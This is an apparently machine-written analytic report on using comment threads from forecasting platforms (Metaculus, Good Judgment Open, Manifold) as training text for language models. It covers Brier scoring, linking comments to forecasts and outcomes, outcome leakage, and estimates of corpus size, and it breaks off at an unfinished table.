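# Comment threads on forecasting platforms as training text for language models

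## The three platforms and why their comments interest model trainers

A forecasting platform is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and someone later checks those probabilities against what happened. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and Manifold are among the best known. For roughly a decade, their users have also argued under the questions about elections, wars, epidemics, prices and new technology. In this report, a *comment* is any text a user posts under a forecasting question, even just "good luck everyone". A *rationale* is a comment, or a text field submitted with a forecast, that gives reasons for a stated probability.

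People who choose training text for language models have a reason to look at comments on forecasting platforms: readers can usually find out whether the arguments were right, often within months, while most arguments elsewhere on the internet are never settled. Many of the comments also include a number that shows how strongly the writer believed the argument. Whether this makes them good training text is less obvious, and much of the answer depends on how the sites work and what they reward.

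### From an intelligence tournament to play money

Good Judgment Open has the longest history. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament with five competing teams. Teams that missed set levels of accuracy had to leave, and according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021), only the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, remained after two years. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best methods of combining its members' forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This measure counts 51% and 99% the same, so it is more forgiving than the tournament's official score, discussed below.

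The tournament ended in 2015, and Good Judgment Open, the public site, started the same year. It is run by Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project. Anyone can register, and forecasters compete for a score and a place in the rankings. The company's people still work on the tournament's data, most recently in June 2026 in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues), which analysed the rationales written by the project's forecasters.

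Metaculus also started in 2015. Its founders include the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Users enter a probability, the site combines the entries, and each person builds up a track record. They don't buy or sell anything, so Metaculus is not a prediction market, as its *FAQ* explains. Reputation is the main reward, though tournaments also pay cash prizes. Metaculus (2025) reported that it had rewritten the whole site and made the code open source, and that more than 17,000 people had registered for a single contest with the investment firm Bridgewater. Its current cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

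Manifold is the youngest and most loosely run of the three. It is a prediction market with a play currency, mana. Users trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. A trader who sees a price of 30% but believes the true chance is 50% expects to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. Users create the markets and write the rules themselves. In one market about Manifold's next big change of direction, the creator promises not to bet and plans to settle edge cases by a poll.

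For a time, Manifold users could also play for cash prizes through sweepstakes. In a March 2025 investor update, Manifold announced that it had closed the sweepstakes and returned to play money. By then it was a team of three, and it hoped to earn its income from business customers through a job board and sponsored tournaments. Mana is still the currency in 2026, and Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review* puts a new account's starting balance at roughly 1,000.

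The most recent change, at least on Metaculus, is that AI programs now compete with human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 274 bots in the summer round of FutureEval, a Metaculus contest between people and programs. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). By November, AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Model trainers can therefore no longer assume that human threads contain the most accurate forecasts available. If the threads are useful for training, it is more likely because of the reasoning in them. Trainers looking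 for human reasoning would also want to remove comments posted by bots, since language models wrote them.

### One question, from opening to resolution

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) reproduces a forecast from Good Judgment Open. *The Economist* had asked whether Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before 1 October 2019. One user answered 5%, reasoning that no North Korean leader had visited the city since the partition of Korea at the end of the Korean War.

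That rationale rests on a *base rate*, how often similar events have happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting point. No such event has happened in about 65 years. It could still happen, so one old rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (0 + 1) / (65 + 2), or about 1.5% a year. An answer of 5% would then allow for the unusually warm diplomacy of 2018.

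The *crowd forecast* is the combined probability of all forecasters on a question at a given time, including this user's 5%. Metaculus calculates it as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, while Manifold uses the market price. Forecasters can revise their numbers while a question is open, and Metaculus has a "Changed my mind" button for people persuaded by someone else's argument. Suppose the Seoul question stays open for 100 days, talks between the two Koreas stall on day 60, and the user then lowers the forecast to 2% and adds a line explaining why.

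Kim did not go to Seoul, so an administrator of the site can settle the question as "no" once the deadline has passed. Officially settling a question once its outcome is known is called *resolution*. Metaculus can also resolve a question as ambiguous if the wording turns out not to fit events, and it annuls a question of the form "if X happens, will Y?" when X does not happen.

Resolution makes it possible to score the user. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which for several forecasts becomes an average:

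$$B = \frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

Each $p$ is a forecast, the matching $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% on something that did not happen scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If Kim had turned up, the same forecast would have scored 0.95² = 0.9025. The intelligence tournament scored forecasts over time, not only at the end, so an update counted from the day the forecaster made it. Under that method, sixty days at 5% and forty days at 2% average about 0.0017 if the event does not happen.

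Very low Brier scores come from easy questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, and skilled forecasters score only somewhat lower on hard questions. On the blog Entropic Thoughts, one forecaster reports scoring 0.21 in a 2025 Metaculus contest and placing 218th out of 4,557, while the crowd forecast scored 0.17.

Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability a person gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If someone believes an event has an 80% chance and reports a probability $p$, the expected score under this rule is 0.8$p$ + 0.2(1 − $p$). This rises until $p$ reaches 100%, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − $p$)² + 0.2$p$², which is smallest at $p$ = 80%. Statisticians call a scoring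 rule proper when reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. A figure of 80% on a platform that uses such a rule is therefore more likely to be what the writer thinks than the same figure in a newspaper column, where nobody scores the forecast.

*Calibration* is a different virtue. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Judging this takes many questions, because a single outcome, such as Kim's staying at home, is compatible with a forecast of 5% or 40%. In October 2026 a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates, with systematic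 bias in some highly consequential areas. This is good evidence about the crowd's forecasts, but not about the comments underneath. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knew that 35% of all questions resolve "yes" and answered 35% every time would be well calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't show which questions were more likely to resolve "yes".

### What a model trainer might want from the threads

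*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word throughout a very large body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This procedure doesn't mark which passages are true or well argued, so what the model learns depends on what the text contains and how often.

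Trainers can influence the training mix by filtering out pages that look like spam or boilerplate, and by giving a source a larger share than its size would give it. For a small source, that means training the model on it several times. During pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of its filtered web crawl. A small collection of text can therefore count for more than its size if trainers decide it is worth repeating.

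The hypothesis is that forecasting threads are worth training on. A forecaster's rationale comes with a probability, while most prose expresses confidence in vague terms such as "may well" or "a real possibility". To predict "5%" after a sentence about 65 years without a visit, a model would have to learn something about how much that kind of evidence should change a person's estimate. The threads also tend to cite evidence, and Metaculus's rules ask commenters to do more than state an opinion. When the Seoul forecaster goes from 5% to 2% and explains why, the thread records someone changing their mind for a stated reason, which is not so common elsewhere online. Readers can later compare the forecasts with what happened.

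That last point is the most distinctive one, and I think the easiest to overrate.

The user wrote about Kim before anyone knew the outcome, so the comment doesn't include the "no" that settled the question. A model pretrained on the comment learns to imitate it just as strongly whether its rationale is sound or confidently mistaken. The outcome helps only if the trainer uses it, such as by keeping or repeating comments from people with good records, or by attaching the result to the text. The hypothesis therefore makes two independent claims. The first is that the unfiltered threads are better training text than the average web page, and the second is that outcomes let a trainer find the better part of them.

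The Brier score is calculated from the forecast and the outcome, without regard to the rationale. If an event doesn't happen, a user who entered 5% and typed "no chance" gets the same 0.0025 as one who entered 5% after looking up the history. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) treats this as a general weakness, in which forecasters pursue a reward that leaves out something the platform or its clients also wanted. The paper's classic example is a forecaster who makes bad forecasts from puppet accounts so that their real account looks better by comparison. Comments can create a milder version of this problem. Where people compete for rank, publishing a good argument helps rivals, so someone who mainly wants to win has a reason to keep their best material private.

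Rationales are also usually optional. Good Judgment Open does not require one, and the intelligence tournament encouraged them but did not require them. Zong and colleagues began with 426,909 forecasts from Good Judgment Open and kept 55,099, about one in eight, after dropping those with little or no text and some others, such as those not in English. The people who write rationales may not be typical of the people who forecast well. Text in the rationale box is also not always a rationale. From July 2022 to February 2023, Good Judgment Open ran an unscored thread, *What forecasting questions should we ask?* (2022), in which it invited users to suggest new questions in that box.

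The platforms give commenters some encouragement through upvotes, and Metaculus tournaments sometimes award prizes for comments. But votes and prizes depend on what readers like, which may not correspond to accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues examined the quality ratings people gave to rationales during the tournament and found that ratings rose strongly with length, although length had essentially no relation to forecast accuracy. A trainer who picked comments by popularity might to a fair extent be picking long ones.

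## How a comment is tied to a forecast and an outcome

To use outcomes, a trainer needs to know what a comment's author predicted, when they predicted it and what then happened. The three platforms keep these facts in different places. Each has an interface (API) that lets programs request data, and how fully a trainer can connect a comment to its forecast and outcome depends on what that interface returns.

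### What each platform stores

Good Judgment Open links comments to forecasts most closely. The site runs on software from Cultivate Labs, whose *forecasts api docs* describe the general product, though settings can vary from site to site. A user who submits a forecast creates a "prediction set", which holds a probability for each possible answer and the user's rationale, if there is one. The probabilities and the rationale therefore share an author, a question and a time. The software also saves the crowd forecast from just before the new forecast came in. In one sample record, the crowd was at 50% when a user entered 42%.

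Users can also post comments and replies under a question without forecasting, and these have no probability attached. Prediction sets also have comment numbers, so the same text may appear in both the list of comments and the list of prediction sets. A trainer who downloads both should check for duplicates.

Even a forecast saved with its rationale may differ from what the writer believed. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that the scoring rule Good Judgment Open used in 2021 was not proper, so forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability they didn't believe.

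A comment on Metaculus belongs to a post, a page that may hold one question, several related questions or none. Outsharp's *Metaculus API*, a third-party guide to the interface, lists what comes with each comment: the text, the time of posting, the parent comment if it is a reply, the votes, whether it is private, and whether its author is a bot or a member of staff. The bot marker lets people training a model remove comments by declared AI forecasters, but not text that a person pasted in from a chatbot.

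Commenters on Metaculus can include their latest forecast with a comment. Outsharp lists this only as a yes-or-no field, so the probability has to come from elsewhere. Metaculus offers a download for each post, with separate files for the question, forecasts, comments and scores. But according to Outsharp, only approved accounts can request particular users' forecasts, and only approved accounts and administrators can download a whole tournament at once. An outsider may therefore get the comment and the crowd forecast but not the commenter's own forecast, unless the commenter included it in the text.

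The crowd's history is easier to get. It is a series of entries, each with a start time, an end time, a forecast and the number of people behind it, so a trainer can look up the entry that covers a given moment. Field names depend on the age of the data. *Updates to Metaculus API* (christian, 2024) announced that the crowd forecast would move to a new place under the name "recency_weighted" and that the resolution would move too, so code written for an older collection will miss both. Because the site's code is open source, Metaculus can also offer a test database, where a trainer can try the matching before requesting real data.

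Metaculus may begin to link private comments, though not public ones, more closely to forecasts. In *add bulk forecast and comment api endpoint* (March 2026), lsabor proposed letting users submit several forecasts in one request, each with a private comment.

Manifold lists comments and trades separately. A comment is linked to a user and a market, while a trade record includes the user, the market, the time, and the price before and after. To join them, a trainer looks for a trade by the same user in the same market shortly before the comment. The user's probability must then be inferred from the trade. In an example from the Manifold documentation, a bet of 10 mana on "yes" moves the price from 53% to 57%. The buyer presumably thought the chance was at least 57%, but may have thought it was 60%, or thought it was 95% and not wanted to risk more mana. Limit orders are slightly more informative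 because the buyer sets a maximum price. Sales are less informative because a seller may need the mana for another market. For most Manifold comments, a trainer can accurately record only a direction and a lower or upper limit on the user's probability.

Administrators settle the questions on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. On Manifold the market's creator usually does, which greatly affects how much the recorded outcome can be trusted.

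### Building one record

Karvetski and colleagues print an example from the intelligence tournament. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The rationale was that time was running out, that the United States still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and that Kim had not signaled that he was willing to discuss them.

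A trainer would start the record with the question and its full criteria, because in this case the title alone would mislead a model. All six governments had to meet at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks, and the answer options also contained a condition about wartime command of South Korean forces. The comment comes next, with its date, because a 2% forecast means something different twelve days before a deadline than a year before.

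Then the trainer adds the author's probability at that time, 2%, and the crowd forecast from just before the author entered that probability. A crowd forecast from a moment later would include the author's number, so on a question with few forecasters, the author's forecast would be compared partly with itself.

The resolution comes last. The talks did not resume, so the outcome is 0. The outcome is best stored in its own field, so that a trainer can show a model the comment without the answer. When Karvetski and colleagues had a language model assess the reasoning in each rationale, they gave it the question, the criteria, the date, the forecast and the rationale, but not the outcome.

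Many comments aren't worth turning into records. The tournament data held 424,764 rationales, but forecasters had picked many of them from a menu of stock phrases. "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times, and the ten most common short phrases made up about 175,000 rationales. Karvetski and colleagues therefore dropped everything under ten words. They also kept only the first rationale each person wrote on a question, because later ones were often procedural and tended to cite the passage of time. After they also limited the data to yes-or-no questions, 55,463 rationales remained.

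The second filter removes most of the cases in which someone changed their mind. A trainer who wants examples of updating would have to keep later rationales and separate the routine ones from the rest.

### Scoring a comment against the crowd

Because easy questions produce low Brier scores, Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with those that other people had made shortly before:

$$D = (c - x)^2 - (p - x)^2$$

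Here $p$ is the forecast, $c$ is the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, and $x$ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The first term is the crowd's Brier score and the second is the forecaster's. A positive difference means the forecaster did better.

The 11 forecasts come from different people and include those without a rationale. Where fewer than 11 existed, the researchers used all that were available, and they left out the first forecast on each question because there was nothing to compare it with. They wanted a running measure of difficulty, not the best possible crowd forecast. The exact number seems to matter little, since using 21 forecasts did not change their main forecast-level result. On average, the forecasts with rationales did slightly worse than this small crowd, by 0.04. About 43% beat it, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

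Suppose a commenter gives an event a 10% chance when the crowd is at 25%. If the event does not happen, the crowd's squared error minus the commenter's is 0.25² − 0.10² = +0.0525. If it does happen, the difference is 0.75² − 0.90² = −0.2475. The loss is almost five times the gain, which is reasonable because the commenter said the event was unlikely.

If the commenter is right and the true chance is 10%, the expected difference is 0.9 × 0.0525 − 0.1 × 0.2475 = +0.0225. If the crowd is right and the true chance is 25%, it is −0.0225.

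| | Event does not happen | Event happens | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | +0.0525 | −0.2475 | |
| How often, if the commenter is right | 90% | 10% | +0.0225 |
| How often, if the crowd is right | 75% | 25% | −0.0225 |

In both cases, the event will probably not happen and the commenter will score +0.0525. Keeping every comment with a positive score would therefore be a very weak filter, since it would keep 90% of such comments when the commenter's probability was right and 75% when it was wrong.

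With the same numbers, a trainer who starts out thinking that the commenter and the crowd are equally likely to be right should raise the chance that the commenter was right from 50% to about 55% if the event does not happen, and lower it to about 29% if it does. The second outcome is more informative but less likely.

A trainer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging score differences over several unrelated questions, but the random part shrinks only with the square root of their number. With a true chance of 10%, the standard deviation of a single score difference is 0.09, four times the expected advantage. The trainer would need 64 questions like this one for the expected advantage to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from luck. Few commenters write rationales on 64 questions in a season. Fewer questions would be enough if the gap between forecaster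 and crowd were larger.

Two hundred comments under one question share one outcome, so they are not unrelated observations. For this purpose they count as something close to one. If the six-party talks had resumed that December, everyone who gave them a low chance would have scored badly, whatever their reasons. The number of resolved questions therefore limits what can be learned from outcomes far more than the number of comments does.

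Even with plenty of data, this score also gives zero to someone who agrees with the crowd, however well they explain why. If one person's argument persuades everybody to move from 25% to 10%, the next person who forecasts 10% with the same argument scores zero. The score measures how much a forecast improved on the existing ones, but a clear explanation of what everyone already believes may still be useful training text.

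### Comments without a clear forecast

Many comments on Metaculus and Manifold include no forecast. The usual solution would be to use the commenter's latest earlier forecast on the same question, within a time limit, because someone who entered 30% in March may no longer believe it when they comment in June. One day seems a sensible starting limit, and a trainer could check a sample of the matches by hand. Metaculus users can also withdraw a forecast or set it to expire, so the latest one may no longer have been active when the commenter wrote.

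Some commenters state their forecast in the text, as in "I'm at 15%". A program can extract these numbers, but it needs to distinguish them from poll results, interest rates and other people's forecasts. If it finds no forecast, the comment can stay in the collection as ordinary text without a score. This is often the case for replies. A reply that only corrects a fact may be the most useful comment in the thread, and giving it a made-up probability would add nothing.

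When a Metaculus post contains several questions, a comment is linked to the post rather than to a specific question. On a page with questions about economic growth in 2025, 2026 and 2027, "this looks too high to me" could refer to any of the three. If the commenter forecast only one of them around that time, matching the comment to that question is fairly safe. Otherwise, a trainer can attach all the commenter's forecasts as a list, or have a language model choose the question from the text and discard the unclear cases. Metaculus says that when staff merge separate questions into a group, the old comments move to the new page with a note marking the move.

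A conditional pair on Metaculus asks about an event both with and without some condition. Metaculus annuls the half whose condition did not come true, so a comment that argues about both halves can be scored on one at most.

Numeric questions need another way of scoring. A Metaculus forecaster answers them with a whole probability curve, which the interface typically stores as 201 points. Karvetski and colleagues dealt with a simpler version in a second dataset, where people gave three numbers: one that they thought the result had a 25% chance of falling below, one for 50% and one for 75%. For each number $q$ with its probability $a$, and a result $x$, the penalty was:

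$$a \cdot \max(x - q, 0) + (1 - a) \cdot \max(q - x, 0)$$

One question in the Metaculus FAQ was about average weekly jobless claims in the United States in July 2021, and it resolved at 395 thousand. A forecaster who had answered 370, 385 and 410 thousand would get penalties of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.25 × 15 = 3.75, which average 5 thousand claims. That average can't be compared with a penalty in dollars or degrees, so Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasts within each question and used the ranks.

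A trainer can also turn the question into a yes-or-no one by reading from the curve the probability that claims would exceed, say, 400 thousand, and scoring that probability in the usual way. The threshold has to come from something fixed in advance, such as the crowd's median on the first day, because a threshold chosen after the result could favor one side. This method also works when the result falls outside the permitted range, as with a Metaculus question on US core inflation in 2021 that resolved as "> 6.5", with no exact figure to put into the formula.

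Numeric resolutions also need a plausibility check. Documentation for the Metaculus interface shows a sample record for a question on how many people would die of COVID-19 before 2021. The resolution field contains about 77.3 million, but the real figure was in the low millions. A trainer who scored forecasters against 77 million would reward the most pessimistic ones. One guess is that a conversion step treated the question's logarithmic scale as linear, in which case the intended value was around 5 million.

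### Outcomes that are missing, wrong or a matter of opinion

Some questions never get a usable outcome. Cultivate's software marks them as voided, Manifold cancels them, and Metaculus labels them "ambiguous" or "annulled". Metaculus says it added "annulled" in April 2023, so "ambiguous" in older data covers both kinds of question. A trainer can keep the comments on all these questions but should leave the outcome empty. A program that converts the empty field to 0 would wrongly credit everyone who predicted "no".

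Long-range questions are more likely to be canceled. *types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of criteria that depend on a particular media outlet, which may have closed by the time the question is due. A collection of scored comments will therefore lean toward short-range questions, even if the original threads did not. Platforms sometimes let a person decide an unclear case instead of canceling it, which means the forecasters were partly predicting how that person would read the rules.

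Manifold creators can also settle a market at a probability. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for events that only partly happened, such as one the creator judges to be 75% "yes". The score difference still works with $x$ = 0.75. For the forecast of 10% against a crowd at 25%, it is −0.1725, the same as weighting the "yes" score by three quarters and the "no" score by one quarter. But if the creator settled at the market's own final price, the settlement reflects forecasters' opinions rather than what happened, and it is better to leave the market out.

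Wrong resolutions are harder to spot. Manifold's undated guidance for moderators lets them correct a result that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the creator's decision is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment on it but not change it. The guidance also tells them not to reopen a market that its creator settled early if the result is very probably right. Someone can settle it again later if events turn out differently. Some recorded outcomes are therefore debatable, and some will change after a trainer has downloaded them. Saving the download date and requesting the outcomes again a few months later would catch some of these changes.

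A few wrongly recorded outcomes can hide much of a good forecaster's advantage. In the earlier example, the commenter at 10% was right and had an expected advantage of 0.0225 over the crowd. If 2% of resolutions were recorded backwards, 11.6% of such events would appear to have happened, and the advantage would fall to about 0.018. At 5% it would be about 0.011, less than half the original, and at a little over 9% it would disappear. Errors worsen the more confident forecaster's score most, so a collection with many errors would lead a trainer to prefer hedged comments. These error rates are assumptions, but they suggest that a trainer should check a few hundred resolutions by hand before relying on any score.

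Some Manifold markets depend on their creator's opinion or behavior. The site's documentation includes one called "What is good?", whose creator promised to settle it in proportion to the answers they found most compelling. One of the answers was "Toyota Camry". The creator of another market asked "Will I write a new blog post today?" and then settled it as "yes", so forecasters were predicting the behavior of the person who would also decide the result. Comments on such markets can be funny or perceptive, and they may be good text, but their scores are little help in judging reasoning from evidence.

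A trainer could filter out many of these markets with simple rules, starting with questions that contain "I" or "my" and then markets with only a handful of traders. The trainer can also use the interface to check whether the creator bet on their own market. If the creator did and the criteria are vague, that is a good reason not to use the outcome, though the bet alone doesn't prove anything improper.

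### Edited text and comments that state the answer

A comment dated before an event may contain words its author added afterward. Cultivate's software stores both when a comment was posted and when it was last updated, so a trainer can drop comments last updated after the outcome was known. Outsharp lists no edit time for comments on Metaculus. An unofficial software package for the older Metaculus interface, *metaculus 0.0.2*, includes commands for changing and deleting comments, so people could edit them under that interface. The safest approach is to download threads while the questions are still open and compare them with a later copy.

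If people delete their embarrassing predictions more often than their good ones, the surviving comments will make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Finding the missing comments would require a copy of the thread saved before they were deleted.

Questions change too. On sites that use Cultivate's software, administrators can publish dated clarifications of a question's criteria. A comment written before a clarification may be a sensible answer to what the question seemed to mean at the time, so the record should include only the clarifications published before the comment.

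The most troublesome comments report the result, such as "It's official, they signed this morning." They cause *leakage*, in which a model that is not supposed to know the outcome receives information from after the forecast date. Threads can stay active long after the answer is public. In one example from the Manifold documentation, the creator of a market on whether Tesla's share price would exceed $275 settled it in August 2024, and the latest comment dates from March 2025.

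Such comments can also get excellent scores. Suppose the crowd is at 40% when an event happens, and the first person to see the news enters 99% and posts a link. The score difference is 0.60² − 0.01², or about +0.36, nearly seven times what the careful commenter got for being right at 10% when the crowd was at 25%. A trainer who kept only the highest-scoring comments could end up selecting for how quickly people read the news.

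Removing only the comments posted after the official resolution can leave some that reveal the answer, since administrators may take days or months to settle a question. A better cutoff is the date the correct answer became known, which administrators can record on Cultivate Labs' platform. The software then marks all later forecasts as invalid. The field is optional, so comments may reveal the answer even when it is empty. On Metaculus and Manifold, a trainer would have to estimate the date from news reports or from the thread itself.

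Dropping comments written when the crowd forecast was above 97% or below 3%, on the assumption that the answer was already out, would remove many announcements but also a lot of honest forecasts about unlikely events. The six-party comment, at 2% with twelve days left, could easily have been among them. It would probably work better to have a language model read each comment and mark those that report the outcome as a fact, with people checking a sample.

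The question's deadline is an even worse cutoff. If a question asks whether something will happen before 1 January, a "yes" can become certain in March, while a "no" usually becomes certain only when time runs out. If every comment posted before the deadline is kept, the ones that announce the outcome will therefore be mostly under questions that resolved "yes". A model trained on those records could learn that a sudden, very confident comment means the event will happen, when the commenter already knew that it had.

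## How much text there is

The three platforms and the intelligence tournament together hold perhaps 70 million tokens of comments. Most of that figure is an estimate, because only some of the comments have been counted. A *token* is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens. Seventy million tokens would fill around 500 novels, but companies now pretrain language models on tens of trillions of tokens.

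### Good Judgment Open and the tournament

The intelligence tournament has the largest and oldest published count, with 424,764 rationales on 498 questions from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues kept 55,463 of these after filtering, with an average of 59.6 words each, or 3.3 million words in total. At that average, the full set would come to 25 million words, but this is too high because the filters removed the short texts. Removing the ten most common stock phrases leaves roughly 250,000 rationales, or 15 million words at the same average. This is still an upper limit because many of the remaining rationales are also short. The true total is between 3.3 and 15 million words, or about 4 to 20 million tokens.

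Zong and colleagues found 426,909 predictions on Good Judgment Open, made by 23,530 people on 441 yes-or-no questions that closed before 9 April 2019. In *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) counted 96,664 forecasts with a written justification on the same platform, also on 441 questions. If the two sets of questions are the same, which isn't certain, these counts suggest that about 23% of forecasts came with text.

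The matching count of 441 questions is more likely to come from a shared list than from coincidence. Good Judgment Open kept adding questions, so anyone who collected all its yes-or-no questions in 2021 should have found well over 441. Kotamraju and Blanco give no collection date. They print an example from early 2021, about a new prime minister of Italy, which suggests a later collection, but the example may not come from their data. The example that Zong and colleagues print, about Kim visiting Seoul before October 2019, may not come from their data either, because the question was probably still open at their April cutoff.

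The lengths fit this reading too. A quarter of the justifications have 10 tokens or fewer, which leaves about 72,500 longer ones. Zong and colleagues also dropped 3,873 forecasts that mostly quoted other sources, texts in other languages, and everyone who had written fewer than five texts. That left 55,099, a plausible number if they started from the same pool. So 23% is a reasonable working figure, though nobody has confirmed it.

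Both counts are at least five years old and leave out questions with more than two possible answers. They may also leave out replies. Good Judgment Inc's *Good Judgment Open* (2024), a small public sample from the site, has 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users. If the whole site had the same ratio of comments to forecasts, counting only the text attached to forecasts would miss more than half of what people wrote. The sample may come from threads with unusually many comments, so the ratio is best treated as an upper limit.

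### Metaculus and Manifold

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold seems to have published a comment total. Manifold is easier to estimate because *StakeBench* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its data was collected. The dataset has 46,562 comments by 3,250 users, written between January 2022 and March 2026 on 191 resolved yes-or-no markets. These are the busiest discussions, because the researchers started with 6,083 markets, found comments on 2,926 and kept only those with at least 100 usable comments.

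The 2,735 markets they dropped at the last step had at most 99 usable comments each, or about 271,000 in total. An average of 20 seems more realistic, which would add about 55,000 comments and bring the total for the markets they searched to roughly 100,000. Manifold also has open markets, markets with several answers and many small markets. Multiplying by five to allow for these gives about 500,000 comments. The five is a guess, but anyone training a model could replace it with a real count because Manifold's bulk downloads include comments.

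Pei and colleagues' sample shows little sign of growth. It peaks at about 3,000 comments a month in 2023 and contains 1,575 from May 2025. However, some of the later discussion is missing because it took place under markets that had not yet resolved.

The estimate for Metaculus is rougher. In about September 2025, its home feed listed seven questions with 0, 0, 0, 4, 9, 11 and 22 comments, an average of 6.6. The feed also showed "1313 comments" on one news post, which is probably 13 printed twice. If the same error turned 1 and 2 into 11 and 22, the average falls to 2.3. Assuming the site has published 20,000 questions in its eleven years, these averages imply between 46,000 and 131,000 comments.

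Seven questions are a tiny sample, and several of these were new, with fewer than ten forecasters. Older questions on popular topics can have far longer threads. Activity also comes in bursts. Metaculus (2025) reported that the opening day of its Bridgewater contest set a record for the number of commenters. Bots make newer totals harder to interpret. If each of the 274 bots in the summer 2026 round of FutureEval posted one comment on each of 100 questions, they would add 27,400 comments, which is large compared with either estimate.

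Pei and colleagues also collected 514,314 comments from Polymarket, where people bet real money. That is eleven times the size of their Manifold collection, but the median Polymarket comment is only 44 characters long, and comments from threads shared by related markets appear more than once.

### How long the comments are

Most comments are short. On Good Judgment Open, a quarter of the justifications have 10 tokens or fewer, half have 23 or fewer, and a quarter have 47 or more. Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, which are close enough to a language model's tokens for a rough estimate. The median justification is a single sentence, and the longest has 1,295 tokens. In the filtered tournament sample, the median is 35 words, partly because of the ten-word minimum. In Pei and colleagues' Manifold sample, the quartiles are 49, 107 and 230 characters, and one comment has 9,132.

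Estimating the total amount of text requires a mean, which a few long comments pull well above the median. Text lengths often follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that they form a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. For a lognormal distribution with median $m$ and quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$:

$$\text{mean} = m \cdot e^{s^2/2}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln(Q_3/Q_1)}{1.35}$$

For Good Judgment Open, $s$ is about 1.15 and the mean is about 44 tokens, nearly twice the median. The 96,664 justifications would therefore hold about 4.3 million tokens. For Manifold, the mean is about 206 characters, or just over 50 tokens. The curve fits the Manifold data well. It predicts that one comment in ten will be longer than 465 characters, and the observed cutoff is about 470.

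The same curve implies that the longest tenth of the justifications on Good Judgment Open contain about 45% of the text, and the shortest quarter only about 3%. Dropping the very short comments would therefore remove very little text, but dropping the long ones, for instance because they look like pasted articles, could remove nearly half the collection.

### The total

The Good Judgment Open total triples if people kept writing at the same rate after April 2019, then doubles if questions with several answers attracted as much text as yes-or-no ones, giving about 26 million tokens. The high estimate also applies the ratio of comments to forecasts from Good Judgment Inc's sample. No length figures are available for Metaculus, so the table uses an assumed length of 80 tokens a comment, about the average in the filtered tournament sample.

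| Millions of tokens | Low | Working estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tournament | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Good Judgment Open | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| Metaculus | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Manifold | 2 | 26 | 82 |
| Total | 14 | 71 | 178 |

The low figures for Good Judgment Open and Manifold cover only comments that researchers have counted. The high figure for Manifold assumes 99 comments on every market that Pei and colleagues dropped, which is certainly too many. The total could well be off by a factor of two or three, but that would make little difference to the comparison with a pretraining corpus.

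### A very small share of a training corpus

Meta reported pretraining Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Rounded up to 100 million tokens, the forecasting comments would make up one token in 150,000 of the Llama 3 corpus, assuming a trainer could get all of them. Training on them once would hardly affect a model.

Trainers can repeat a small source, but repeated text is worth less than new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as four times as much new text. After that the benefit shrank. They fitted a curve in which $k$ passes are worth this many passes' worth of new text:

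$$1 + 15.4 \left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/15.4}\right)$$

| Passes | Tokens read | Share of 15 trillion | Worth in new text |
|---|---|---|---|
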